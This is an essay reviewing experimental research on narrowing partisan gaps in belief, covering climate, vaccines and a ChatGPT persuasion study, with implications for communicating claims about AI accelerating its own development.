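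It isn't yet clear who would count as a counter-stereotypical messenger on AI acceleration. Neither party is known for denying that AI is speeding up its own development, so neither has a member who would surprise people by accepting it. Choosing a Republican to reassure Republicans might suggest that the claim had come from Democrats. A pair of speakers from both parties would avoid this, but there is little evidence that such pairs work. Trump and Fauci cancelled out each other's effects in 2020, but Fauci was a civil servant, not a Democratic politician.

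Even a successful messenger reaches only one audience, and only briefly. The climate ads ran for a month and the vaccine ads for less than three weeks, after which people went back to their usual news and politicians. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes voters who follow the signals of their party and preferred media almost mechanically, with little regard for accuracy. One dissenting speaker does little to change those signals. Trump had far more influence over Republicans than any general or former congressman, and he recommended COVID-19 vaccines several times in 2021, but the partisan gap outlasted his endorsements. A later review, *Vaccine communication*, describes vaccination in the United States as a distinctly politicized issue.

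## Appeals to values and protection of identity

A communicator who can't find a Republican willing to speak can still change the message Republicans hear. Moral reframing means arguing from values the audience already holds. Self-affirmation means asking people to reflect on something they value about themselves before they see an unwelcome fact. Researchers who study solution aversion change the remedy presented with the facts.

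All three methods rely on the assumption that people resist a claim partly for reasons other than the evidence. If Republicans doubt climate science only because the sources they trust tell them to, these methods can do much less to persuade them.

### Moral reframing

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care (protecting others from harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity (sacredness and disgust at contamination). In surveys, American liberals say they rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. Campaigners who write from liberal values may therefore fail to persuade conservatives, even with good evidence.

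In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) first checked whether environmental messages rely on liberal values. Coders rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces from 0 to 6 on each moral concern. Care scored highest in both. In the videos, it averaged 3.66, compared with 2.21 for purity.

They then ran an experiment with 308 people recruited through Craigslist. One group read an article about the harm people do to nature, and another read about how contaminated the environment has become and why people should purify it. A third group read a history of neckties. The purity article told readers to "regard the pollution of the places we live in to be disgusting". Its pictures showed smog over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of garbage.

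The table shows how much higher conservatives scored after the purity article than after each of the others, in points on the rating scales.

| Outcome | Compared with neckties | Compared with the harm article | Gap between liberals and conservatives after the purity article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-environmental attitudes | +0.39 | +0.60 | Not detectable |
| Support for environmental laws | +0.29 (not significant) | +0.56 | Not detectable |
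| Belief in global warming | +0.42 | +0.64 | Smaller, but still there |

Liberals' environmental attitudes did not change detectably, so the gap narrowed because conservatives' attitudes changed. The slope linking ideology to belief in global warming was about half as steep after the purity article (0.24) as after the necktie article (0.45).

These results are striking for one short article, but the "conservatives" were not very conservative. The sample leaned liberal, and Feinberg and Willer estimated the scores of a person one standard deviation to the right of its average. That person would be at about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), where the midpoint is 4. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about firm conservatives, who account for much of the partisan gap.

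Comparing the purity article with the harm article also overstates the purity article's effect. Conservatives who read about harm scored somewhat lower than those who read about neckties, and that gap accounts for between a third and a half of the purity article's lead over the harm article. The gap may be noise, but the necktie article is the safer comparison. The two environmental articles also differed in subject as well as in moral language. Dirty drinking water is a more immediate problem than a dying coral reef, and conservatives may have responded to that.

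The result on global warming is the most relevant to a factual dispute, and the oddest. The purity article was about pollution and garbage, not evidence of warming, yet conservatives who read it became more convinced that the planet is warming. Perhaps they came to like the environmental cause more and then accepted a belief that goes with it. The result is encouraging for campaigners, but these readers weren't responding to evidence about warming.

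In experiments, Wolsko and colleagues (2016) tested a patriotic message that urged readers to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty" by looking after the land. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) report in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* that this message narrowed the divide on conservation intentions, climate attitudes and donations, compared with a message about reducing harm.

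### Strengthening a view or changing it

An appeal to someone's values can change their mind or make them surer of what they already thought. Two experiments published in 2014 separated these effects. The researchers wrote short statements on immigration, the environment, markets, social programs and education, worded to appeal to each of the five moral concerns. Every statement took the conservative side in the first experiment, which had 569 American participants, and the liberal side in the second. Participants wrote arguments for the statements before giving their own opinions, while a control group gave its opinions first.

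Value appeals reliably strengthened existing views. Conservatives became more conservative after reading conservative positions framed in terms of loyalty, authority or purity, and liberals more liberal after reading liberal positions framed in terms of care or fairness. The evidence that value appeals changed minds was weaker. Conservatives moved somewhat toward liberal positions framed in terms of conservative values, but liberals did not move toward conservative positions framed in terms of liberal ones. Part of any change may also have come from participants writing arguments, since the control group had not yet written any.

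Both sides can use moral language. An opponent of climate policy can say that the American way of life is sacred and that regulators have no right to sacrifice it. If value appeals strengthen existing views more easily than they change them, a public debate full of such appeals would probably widen the partisan gap, even if a single well-made message narrowed it in a survey.

### Failures to replicate

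Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered test with 705 American adults. Three groups read short messages about protecting the environment out of loyalty to the country, respect for authority or concern for purity. A fourth read an environmental message with no added moral language. The moral wording did not detectably change the link between conservatism and people's intentions to conserve, or whether they asked for more information.

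This counts only partly against the earlier results. With the plain message, intentions fell by 0.15 points for each step toward the conservative end of the scale. Given the margins of error, none of the three moral messages could have removed that link entirely, but the purity message could have cut it by about half. Kim and colleagues did not measure belief in climate change, and their messages were only a few sentences long, without pictures. The study is therefore good evidence that adding a few moral words does little, but weaker evidence that a full article would do little.

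They also report that Crawford, in an unpublished preregistered study from 2018, failed to reproduce a main result of Wolsko's team. But Çavdar reproduced the purity result with a Turkish sample in 2021. Hurst and Stern found in 2020 that a message appealing to a wide range of values, including national security, raised conservatives' support for moving away from fossil fuels but had little effect on their own intended actions.

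*Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) cites one of the more encouraging results, a pandemic experiment in which reframed videos weakened conservatives' beliefs against masks for at least a week. It also cites several failures. Proponents of moral reframing reply that researchers may have designed some of the failed messages badly, because a reframed message has to stir the right moral emotion and sound natural to its audience. That's plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the wording unless someone can say in advance which messages are well designed.

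Pooling the results doesn't settle the matter either. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments with a control group, but only three samples tested moral messages. Their average effect was almost exactly zero, and a new study's result might fall anywhere from −0.78 to 0.79, a range that includes large effects in both directions. The estimates for messages about national security (0.06) and the economy (0.02) also came from only three or four samples each.

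### How far partisans' moral intuitions differ

Moral reframing assumes that liberals and conservatives have different moral instincts. Most of the evidence for this comes from questionnaires in which people rate how much they care about abstract principles, such as respect for authority. In 2022, researchers instead showed 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons pairs of specific acts and asked which was worse. For example, a person might compare lying about days off work with leaving a dog out in the rain to punish it.

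The left and right ranked the 74 acts almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91 in the United States and 0.94 in Britain. Conservatives put no more weight on purity than liberals did. When other Americans compared the abstract statements from the usual questionnaire, the correlation was only 0.37.

This makes the purity result harder to explain, because if conservatives aren't especially sensitive to contamination, it's unclear why an article about contamination would move them more than it moves liberals. It doesn't show that partisans share moral reactions to climate change, since the acts were deliberately unpolitical.

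Conservative readers may have recognized the language and, as Feinberg and Willer suggest, taken the writer for a fellow conservative. Moral reframing would then work partly like a messenger from the audience's own side, and it might stop working once readers saw who had written the message. In a 2024 thesis, *Moral Values and Ideology*, Reeves found that moral frames could influence Americans' climate attitudes, but that those attitudes still depended largely on ideology.

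### Self-affirmation

Claude Steele, the psychologist who proposed self-affirmation theory in the 1980s, argued that people need to feel good and competent overall but don't need to be right about everything. A fact that embarrasses a person's party threatens one source of self-respect. The fact should be easier to accept if the person has just been thinking about another source.

In the usual exercise, people choose the value that matters most to them from a list that includes values such as friendship, humor and religious faith, then spend a few minutes writing about why it matters. A control group writes about a value unimportant to them. The value should be unrelated to the dispute, so the exercise doesn't change the message. For example, a Republican might write about being a good parent before reading an article on climate change.

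Early results were promising. In experiments published in 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele showed people evidence against their own view of the death penalty. Those who had done the exercise found the evidence more persuasive than those who had not. In a further experiment, on abortion, the exercise made people more critical of an advocate who agreed with them. It therefore seems to have made people judge arguments more fairly rather than just making them easier to persuade, which is close to ideal when evidence is ambiguous.

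Later political tests of self-affirmation were disappointing. In experiments published in 2019, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that showing people graphs reduced false political beliefs, but self-affirmation had no consistent effect. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, published jointly by several research teams in 2022, covers policy attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy theories, feelings about the other party and judgments of news sources. The teams used different versions of the exercise and consistently found little effect.

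The purpose of that paper was to present null results, so it isn't a representative sample of attempts. But it reports too many failures for one badly designed exercise to explain. Perhaps most people answering a political survey don't feel threatened. A Republican who thinks climate scientists are biased can dismiss their findings calmly, and writing about friendship gives that person no reason to trust the scientists more.

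Even if the exercise worked, it would be hard to use outside a laboratory. A newspaper can't make its readers write a paragraph about their families before reading the news. A moderator could include the exercise in a citizens' assembly or a briefing for legislators, where people have already agreed to spend a day on the subject, but this would reach a few hundred people at most, and some of them would wonder what the exercise was for.

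### Solution aversion

People often hear about a problem and a proposed remedy together. If they hate the remedy, they can avoid it by denying the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested whether this helps explain Republican doubts about climate science.

In their best-known experiment, all participants read the same forecast of rising temperatures, but some read that the remedy was taxes or government regulation, and others that it was new technology and the free market. According to IFLScience, 22% of Republicans who read about regulation said the world would warm as much as scientists expect, compared with 55% of those who read about the market remedy. Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. The partisan gap was therefore about 33 points smaller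 with the market remedy. Campbell's explanation was that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

A difference of 33 points corresponds to an effect size of about 0.9, while the climate messages that Rode and colleagues pooled averaged 0.08. An effect more than ten times the usual size, from a single experiment, is probably an overestimate. Rode and colleagues left the experiment out of their analysis because it compares one remedy with another, whereas the pooled studies compare a message with no message.

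The missing control group matters in practice. If 50% of Republicans would have accepted the forecast with no remedy attached, nearly all of the difference between the two groups would have come from regulation putting people off, and the best advice would be to publish the facts without a remedy. If 25% would have accepted it, the difference would have come from the market remedy winning people over, and publishing the facts alone would do little good.

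Solution aversion isn't limited to conservatives. In another of their four studies, Campbell and Kay found a similar pattern of skepticism about crime among supporters of gun control. Some Republicans might doubt evidence of AI acceleration if it came with a call to pause AI development, and some Democrats might doubt it if it came with a call to cut regulation and outrun China.

In a related theory, Kahan, the critic of the gateway belief model, argues that a person's opinion on climate change has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so people tend to accept the evidence that suits their group. Someone who admires business and technology hears "climate change is serious" as an accusation against both. They might not hear it that way if the message also presents technology as a remedy.

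Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, tested this with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. The work appeared in a journal in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. Participants all read the same invented article, which was assembled from two real papers and warned that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. They then rated how sound the research was and how dangerous climate change is.

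Each person had first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering, or large-scale technical intervention in the climate, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting sunlight. The third, read by a control group, was about developers paying for traffic lights.

After reading about geoengineering, people with opposing values disagreed less about whether the research was sound. The story also made readers slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group was, although critics of geoengineering had warned that it would make people complacent. Kahan and colleagues sorted people by their attitudes to hierarchy and individualism, not by party, so the result doesn't directly measure the partisan gap. But their main outcome, whether people on different sides would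 judge the same evidence alike, is unusually relevant to AI acceleration.

These results could reflect distrust of the writer as well as dislike of the remedy. A text that recommends a carbon tax sounds as if a Democrat wrote it, and a Republican may reasonably trust it less. The experiments can't distinguish this distrust from a wish to avoid the tax. *Controversy matters*, a 2017 experiment, comes closer to testing it. Participants read a scientist's article on the flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The article contained facts alone, facts with a call to warn the public, or facts with a call for regulation. Recommending a remedy helped the scientist's credibility in some cases and hurt it in one, so a rule that scientists should never discuss remedies would go too far.

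A correlation between belief in a problem and support for a policy is weak evidence of which causes the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change predicted support for climate policy more strongly among Republicans than among Democrats. As they point out, doubt about the problem could reduce support for the policy, or dislike of the policy could produce the doubt.

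A larger experiment casts some doubt on the broader idea that people deny climate change because denial is convenient. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, gave some of their 4,000 American participants a financial reason to play down climate change, and found no evidence that they did. This result is a reason to replicate Campbell and Kay with a control group and a few thousand people, but it isn't itself a failed replication, because saving a few dollars is not the same as protecting a political principle.

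### Why advocates rarely reframe

People seldom appeal to their opponents' values unless someone suggests it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe a 2015 paper in which fewer than 10% of participants did so when writing a message to persuade the other side. When the researchers offered other participants a choice between a text reframed to fit the opponents' values and an ordinary one, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives thought the reframed text would persuade more people. Of those, 80% of the liberals and 94% of the conservatives said they would use it. So only about half of all the liberals both thought the reframed text more persuasive and were willing to use it.

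To find the reasons, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla then asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop for conservatives and to choose between an environmental message in conservative language and one in liberal language. Of these participants, 73% chose the conservative version, mostly because they thought it would work better. Those who refused it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs, and many who chose it also felt less honest about using it. The choice was hypothetical, and nobody the participants knew was watching them make it.

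Appeals framed in the other side's moral language appear to be harder to use in public settings. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments by Monica Gamez-Djokic and colleagues on whether people would share a message on social media. Liberals were less willing to share a message for abortion rights when it spoke of the sanctity of the family than when it spoke of autonomy and harm. In an experiment with 1,468 people, they reacted the same way to a message against separating immigrant families. There were some signs that the reluctance was stronger in public. Conservatives shared messages for their own causes about equally, whichever moral language was used.

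Although the sharing in these experiments was hypothetical, a liberal group that writes in the language of loyalty and purity may lose the supporters who would normally pass its message on. The liberals in the experiments thought such language would spread conservative values, and some might well conclude that the group had changed sides. A conservative group probably faces less of this risk when it borrows liberal language. This asymmetry is another reason to leave the writing to people who already hold the values in question, since they don't have to pretend.

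### Changing the argument without changing the facts

Tailoring a message to each group's values can look like manipulation. If a communicator tells conservatives that a problem is about purity and tells liberals that it is about harm, both groups may wonder why they should trust the message.

A problem can be bad for several reasons at once. Pollution harms people and fouls rivers, so a writer who stresses a different effect to each audience hasn't deceived anyone. It becomes deceptive if the versions differ on the size of the problem, how certain it is, or how well a remedy would work. A writer can check for this by comparing the factual statements in each version, which should match. The writer should also be comfortable with both audiences reading both versions.

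*Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (Skuce, 2015) argues that the geoengineering experiment fails this check. In the invented news story, scientists presented geoengineering as a necessary and more effective alternative to stricter limits on emissions. Skuce objects that this bore no relation to mainstream scientific opinion, or even to what advocates of geoengineering think. A false story can still reveal how people react to a remedy, so Skuce goes too far in concluding that the experiment didn't show what it claimed to. But the criticism does rule out using that story in public. An honest version would have to describe geoengineering as risky and no substitute for cutting emissions, and the experiment doesn't show whether that version would reduce disagreement as much.

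Accurate statements can still mislead if they strengthen a belief they don't support. Conservatives who read about garbage became more convinced of global warming, even though garbage is not evidence of warming. An appeal to values can fairly give people a reason to care about a claim or consider the evidence for it, but it can't show that the claim is true. The facts about AI acceleration are uncertain, so a writer who uses values to raise readers' confidence in a claim about it makes them more confident than the evidence justifies.

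### Effects on belief and on policy support

Changing the proposed remedy is the best-supported way to narrow the gap on a factual belief. In Campbell and Kay's work, it changed the share of Republicans who accepted a temperature forecast, and in the geoengineering experiment it reduced disagreement about the evidence. Both results need larger replications, and the first may show only that a disliked remedy lowers acceptance of the forecast.

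Only one of the experiments described here found that moral reframing narrowed the partisan gap in belief that the planet is warming, and a gap remained. Most of the others measured attitudes, intentions or support for policies, and the results on intentions were poor. Moral reframing is better suited to winning support for a policy among people who already accept that the problem exists. Self-affirmation has not reliably narrowed the partisan gap in either belief or policy support.

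Across the climate experiments that Rode and colleagues pooled, messages raised belief that climate change is happening by 0.12 and support for policy by only 0.01, so policy support is not generally easier to change than belief. Presenting a different remedy doesn't solve this problem. Republicans who accept a forecast because it comes with green technology have not become more supportive of a carbon tax.

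## Head-to-head trials, fading effects and counter-messages

Separate studies are a poor guide to which method works best. Campbell and Kay changed the proposed remedy and got an effect more than ten times the usual size, but their participants and questions differed from those in the tests of consensus messages and moral reframing. In a megastudy, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning people in one large sample to many different messages and asking everyone the same questions.

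### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) assigned 59,440 people to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The consensus message stated that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the planet is warming mainly because of human activity. The moral message appealed to authority, purity and loyalty to one's country. In one exercise, meant to make climate change feel closer, participants read about recent disasters in their own country and wrote about the effects on their community. In another, they wrote a letter for a child they knew to read 25 years later.

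Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies on a scale from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about climate on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid to plant one tree for each page completed.

Even the strongest effects on opinion among the eleven approaches tested were small. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points, and the letter raised policy support by 2.6 points. These effect sizes, about 0.09 and 0.13, are similar to the average effect of consensus messages on belief in earlier studies. Alarming facts increased willingness to share by 12%. None of the approaches increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

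Other messages worked better than the consensus and moral messages. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) split 51,224 of the participants, from 60 countries, into a more liberal and a more conservative half within each country. The consensus message did not detectably raise belief or policy support in either half. The moral message raised belief only among liberals, the opposite of its purpose, and did not raise policy support in either half.

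Consensus messages may still affect belief despite this result. Three of the four belief questions were about how serious or urgent climate change is, while the message covered only its cause. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise. With only about 2,100 people per message in each half, the trial had a margin of error of around 0.06 standard deviations and could have missed an effect at the low end of the usual range.

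Effects also seemed to differ between countries. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues report that telling people what percentage of their own country agrees that climate change is a global emergency raised belief by 5% in the United States and Denmark but lowered it by 7% in Romania and 5% in India. Only about 34 Romanians and 57 Indians would have seen that message, so the margins of error on the two declines are roughly 11 and 9 points, and among 60 countries, chance alone will produce some differences like these. The American increase is more reliable because roughly 600 Americans would have seen the message.

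### Gaps that stayed the same, and one that opened

In the control group, liberals scored 6.5 points higher than conservatives on belief and 3.4 points higher on policy support. No message detectably changed the gap in belief, although five raised belief among both liberals and conservatives.

On policy support, only the alarming facts changed the gap, widening it by 1.7 points because conservatives became less supportive. That may be a real backfire, but with eleven messages and two measures of opinion, at least one of the 22 results will usually look significant by chance. These gaps are also much smaller than the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate, so there was little polarization to reduce. The final analysis also left out 36% of the people who completed the study.

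In the tree-planting task, liberals and conservatives who saw no message did about the same amount, averaging 5.0 and 5.1 pages. Eight of the eleven messages and exercises reduced planting among conservatives, and four reduced it among liberals. In six cases the drop was reliably larger among conservatives. The consensus message increased planting among liberals and had no detectable effect on conservatives.

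Impatience probably caused part of the overall drop, since the longer exercises used up time that people might have spent on the trees. But the difference between liberals and conservatives remained after the researchers adjusted for time. They suggest that conservatives are less willing to plant trees once someone presents it as a solution to climate change. If so, a message can create a political divide over something both sides were equally happy to do. That is a serious concern for a claim like AI acceleration, which isn't yet clearly tied to a party.

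### American climate trials and vaccine reminders

Two newer climate trials used only American participants, and moral messages did better in them. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 exercises among 7,624 adults. One group chose the moral value that mattered most to them, wrote about it and read a message connecting it to climate change. Afterward they thought climate-friendly actions would do more good and were slightly more willing to share news articles, but the trial detected no increase in what they planned to do themselves. The six exercises that did raise intentions all involved thinking about the future.

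*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 US residents and measured advocacy, such as joining a climate group or writing to a representative. The most consistently effective message combined examples of successful campaigns with the promise that taking part would make people happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. An appeal to purity asked people to write about whether America's natural world should be kept "pure and sacred". It was also among the most effective messages, and it worked even among Republicans.

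That is a better result than Kim and colleagues got from a few sentences of moral wording, and it supports the view that moral reframing needs to be developed more fully. It doesn't show that the partisan gap narrowed, because Democrats may have gained just as much. It also doesn't show a change in belief, since people can write to a representative about a problem they already accepted. *Preregistration*, the published plan for a trial of 20 texts about climate scientists, cites a discouraging 2025 test in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

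Goldwert and colleagues also tested a bipartisan message, in which Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Rob Portman celebrated a bill together. The researchers highlight two other messages in their summary. Many Republicans may not have seen McConnell and Portman as on their side by then.

Vaccine megastudies are larger and measure what people do. *A guide to megastudies* describes one in which nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients received one of 22 text messages about flu shots, or none, in the fall of 2020. Every message raised vaccination. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) covered 3.66 million CVS pharmacy patients in the fall of 2022. Reminder texts raised the share who got a COVID-19 booster within 30 days from about 5% to 6%.

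Two of the CVS texts test the effect of naming a messenger, because one said that boosters "are recommended" and the other said that the CDC recommends them. After 30 days the two had almost the same effect. After 90 days, the version naming the CDC had added 1.05 percentage points and the plain version 0.87. The difference is probably real, though it is one of many that a reader could pick out of the results. The recipients had also all accepted their original vaccinations, so the result is weak evidence about people who distrusted the CDC.

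Offering a free ride to the pharmacy added no benefit, although behavioral scientists and members of the public had both predicted it would work better than the other reminders. Experts may likewise misjudge which message about AI acceleration will work best.

The table puts these trials beside the studies of single methods. "Both sides" means liberals and conservatives in the 60-country data.

| Method | Belief | Policy support | Behavior | Political gap |
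|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus message | About 0.1 in pooled studies; no detectable effect in 60 countries | Close to zero | More vaccinations in the Czech Republic; more trees from liberals only | Little or no change in belief |
| Messenger from the audience's own side | Up among Republicans in small trials | No clear evidence | Possible small rise in vaccinations | Narrower in one pilot; wider when Trump endorsed a vaccine |
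| Moral reframing | Up among liberals in 60 countries | No detectable effect in 60 countries | More US advocacy, including among Republicans | Narrower in some small studies, unchanged in others |
| Self-affirmation | No consistent effect | Little effect | No clear evidence | Little effect |
| A more acceptable remedy | Large effect in one experiment | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Narrower in two experiments |
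| Letter to a future adult | Up on both sides | Up on both sides | Fewer trees on both sides | No detectable change in belief or policy support |
| Making climate change feel closer | Up on both sides | Up among liberals | Fewer trees on both sides | No detectable change in belief or policy support |
| Alarming facts | No detectable effect | Down among conservatives | Fewer trees on both sides | Slightly wider on policy support |

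No method does well on every measure. Changing the proposed remedy has the best experimental record of narrowing the partisan gap, but none of the megastudies tested it.

### How long the effects last

In most of these studies, people answered questions minutes after reading a message. The longest follow-up was in the Czech study, where people who saw charts of doctors' views in March were still more likely to be vaccinated in November. In Poland, a consensus message raised perceived agreement for at least a week but never changed attitudes. Reframed videos about masks affected some beliefs for at least a week.

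The CVS reminders lost some of their effect over time. The plain reminder raised booster uptake by 1.01 percentage points after 30 days and by 0.87 after 90, a loss of about a seventh. The text about high local infection rates lost a quarter of its effect, and the one that cited the CDC lost almost none.

But people who got a booster because of a text could not undo it later, so the effect shrank only because people without a reminder gradually caught up. Beliefs can change back, so a message's effect would probably fade faster on a factual question, such as whether AI is speeding up its own development, than it did in the vaccine studies.

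Small effects make fading hard to measure. Suppose a consensus message raises belief by 0.10 standard deviations and half of that disappears within a month. Researchers would need about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting the initial effect, but about 12,500 returning participants to detect what remained. The 63-country trial had only about 9,900 people for each comparison between a message and the control group. A follow-up that finds no effect may therefore mean that the effect has gone or that it has become too small to detect. It would be even harder to detect the fading of a change in the partisan gap.

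### What opposition does to a message

Participants in these trials usually see one message and no reply, whereas a public claim about AI would meet opposition within hours. Bolsen and Druckman included such opposition in their experiment in *Do Partisanship and Politicization Undermine the Impact of Scientific Consensus*. In July 2014 they surveyed 1,329 Americans, some of whom read that a report by 300 experts had concluded climate change "is primarily due to human activities".

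Others read about the same report after a passage saying that politics nearly always influences scientific work, that advocates pick the evidence they like, and that some people therefore think the human role is too uncertain to judge. Another group also read a warning before this passage, and another read a correction with the same wording after it. The table combines the results for Democrats and Republicans, and its percentages are calculated from the paper's statistical model.

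| What people read | Thought most scientists agree | Belief in human causes, compared with control (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message (control) | 53% | |
| Consensus message | 71% | +0.17 |
| Politicized consensus message | 55% | −0.22 |
| Warning, then politicized message | 59% | −0.06 |
| Politicized message, then correction | 55% | −0.13 |

A short paragraph expressing doubt erased nearly all of the consensus message's 18-point gain in perceived agreement. It also left belief about 0.4 points lower than the consensus message alone did, with a margin of error of about 0.3. The paragraph gave people a reason to discount experts in general, without mentioning either party or disputing any scientific finding. It would need hardly any editing to work against a report on AI acceleration.

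The effect of the unopposed consensus message depended on how much people knew. Among those who scored low on a quiz about politics, science and energy, it raised belief by about half a point in both parties. Among those who scored high, it raised belief by 0.35 points for Democrats and lowered it by 0.35 for Republicans, so the partisan gap grew from about 1.6 points to 2.3. The drop among high-scoring Republicans is not distinguishable from zero on its own, and each of these groups had only 30 to 60 people per message, so Bolsen and Druckman go too far in calling it a backfire. The evidence that the gap widened is slightly better, since the increase of about 0.7 points has a margin of error of about 0.6.

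Opponents can also attack the claim that scientists agree. Dolan describes how Hannah Logemann and colleagues reanalyzed two experiments in which Americans saw a fabricated petition, supposedly signed by thousands of scientists who reject human-caused climate change. In the smaller experiment, all 207 participants had first read a consensus message, but the petition still lowered their estimates of scientific agreement and, to a lesser extent, their belief that the climate is changing. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, the petition lowered perceived agreement, belief in human causes, worry and support for action compared with a neutral task.

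The participants were mostly liberal and well educated, so misinformation can affect people who have no political reason to welcome it. With that sample, though, the experiments provide little evidence about the partisan gap. The petition would widen the gap if conservatives react more strongly, but the gap could even shrink if they already assume that scientists disagree, because their belief in a consensus would have less room to fall.

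A third line of attack is to link the source to a political party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment from the winter of 2025–26 in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic claim that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Some people had first read that it was trained on data skewed toward the other party's sources. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

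Agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the attack, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest attack. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People were also persuaded less after the attack than after a milder message, which said that ChatGPT has biases that AI companies try to correct, so mentioning a party reduced persuasion beyond any effect of general doubt about chatbots. People who saw the attack stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more.

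Almost three quarters of the persuasive effect remained, which is encouraging, and Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally. But each group had read that ChatGPT was biased against its own side. In real life, politicians usually accuse a source of favoring one side, and mainly their own supporters listen. If only one party had heard the attack, its supporters would have moved 0.34 points less than the other party's. That gap, about 0.24 standard deviations, is twice the usual effect of a consensus message on belief.

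### Advance warnings

An advance warning tells people that they are about to meet a misleading argument and, ideally, explains what is wrong with it. Psychologists compare this to vaccination because people practice on a weak version of the argument before they meet the full one. The warning is supposed to make them more alert to manipulation and give them a reply.

Bolsen and Druckman's warning failed to restore the effect of the consensus message, but they cite two earlier studies, one of their own from 2015 and one by van der Linden's team from 2017, in which warnings did counter misleading claims about climate change. They think the failed warning was probably too weak. It told readers that there is "virtually no uncertainty" about the human role but didn't explain why political disputes over evidence leave the scientific conclusion intact, so readers had no counterargument to use. The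 test was also imprecise. The warning recovered 3 of the 16 percentage points that politicization had removed, but the margin of error was about 10 points, so it could have recovered most of them or none.

Giving people facts in case they need them seems to do little. One of the CVS reminders included a link to information about boosters and a number for reaching a pharmacist, but it did no better than the plain reminder.

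A deeper problem with warning people about misleading claims on AI acceleration is that somebody has to know which claims are misleading. A fabricated petition is clearly misleading, but a skeptic who says that progress is faster only because companies bought more chips may be right. Warning people against that argument would discourage a reasonable doubt. A fair warning could cover only tactics that are misleading whatever the truth turns out to be, such as inventing experts or quoting half of a company's statement.

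### Whether prevention is easier than repair

Many people who work on science communication think it is easier to keep a claim from becoming partisan than to depolarize it afterward. This makes sense, because until a claim becomes partisan, nobody risks their standing by accepting it and there are no party cues to overcome. Direct evidence for this view is harder to find.

*Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus* (Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments with more than 1,500 Americans who held false beliefs. Participants learned why scientific consensus is valuable and how to recognize it, then read a news article about a consensus that contradicted their belief. This corrected more people's beliefs about genetically engineered food than the consensus alone did, but it appeared not to help on climate change.

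Factional coding could explain the difference, since climate change divides the American parties far more than modified food does. But there are other explanations:

- People who still reject climate science have probably heard about the consensus many times. Those whom it could persuade may have changed their minds years ago, which leaves a more stubborn group. Fewer people have heard what scientists think about modified food.
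- Accepting climate change seems to commit a person to expensive policies. Accepting that modified food is safe commits them to nothing, and may even save them money.
- The extra lesson might have a similar small effect on both subjects, which the climate data were too noisy to reveal.

The first two explanations still favor acting early, but for reasons that have little to do with party. If repetition weakens a message, it works best on people who haven't heard it. And if people resist a claim because they dislike the proposed remedy, the claim is easiest to accept before anyone has attached a policy to it.

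Bolsen and Druckman's experiment contains a small test of timing, because some people read the same text before the politicized message and others read it after. The share who thought scientists agree was 59% with the early version and 55% with the late one, a difference well within the margin of error. But climate change had been partisan for years by 2014, so even the early version came only a few minutes before the politicized message, long after the issue had become partisan. A proper test would start with a claim that isn't yet partisan. Researchers would give some people the expert view before a party cue and others the same view afterward, then compare the partisan gaps some weeks later.

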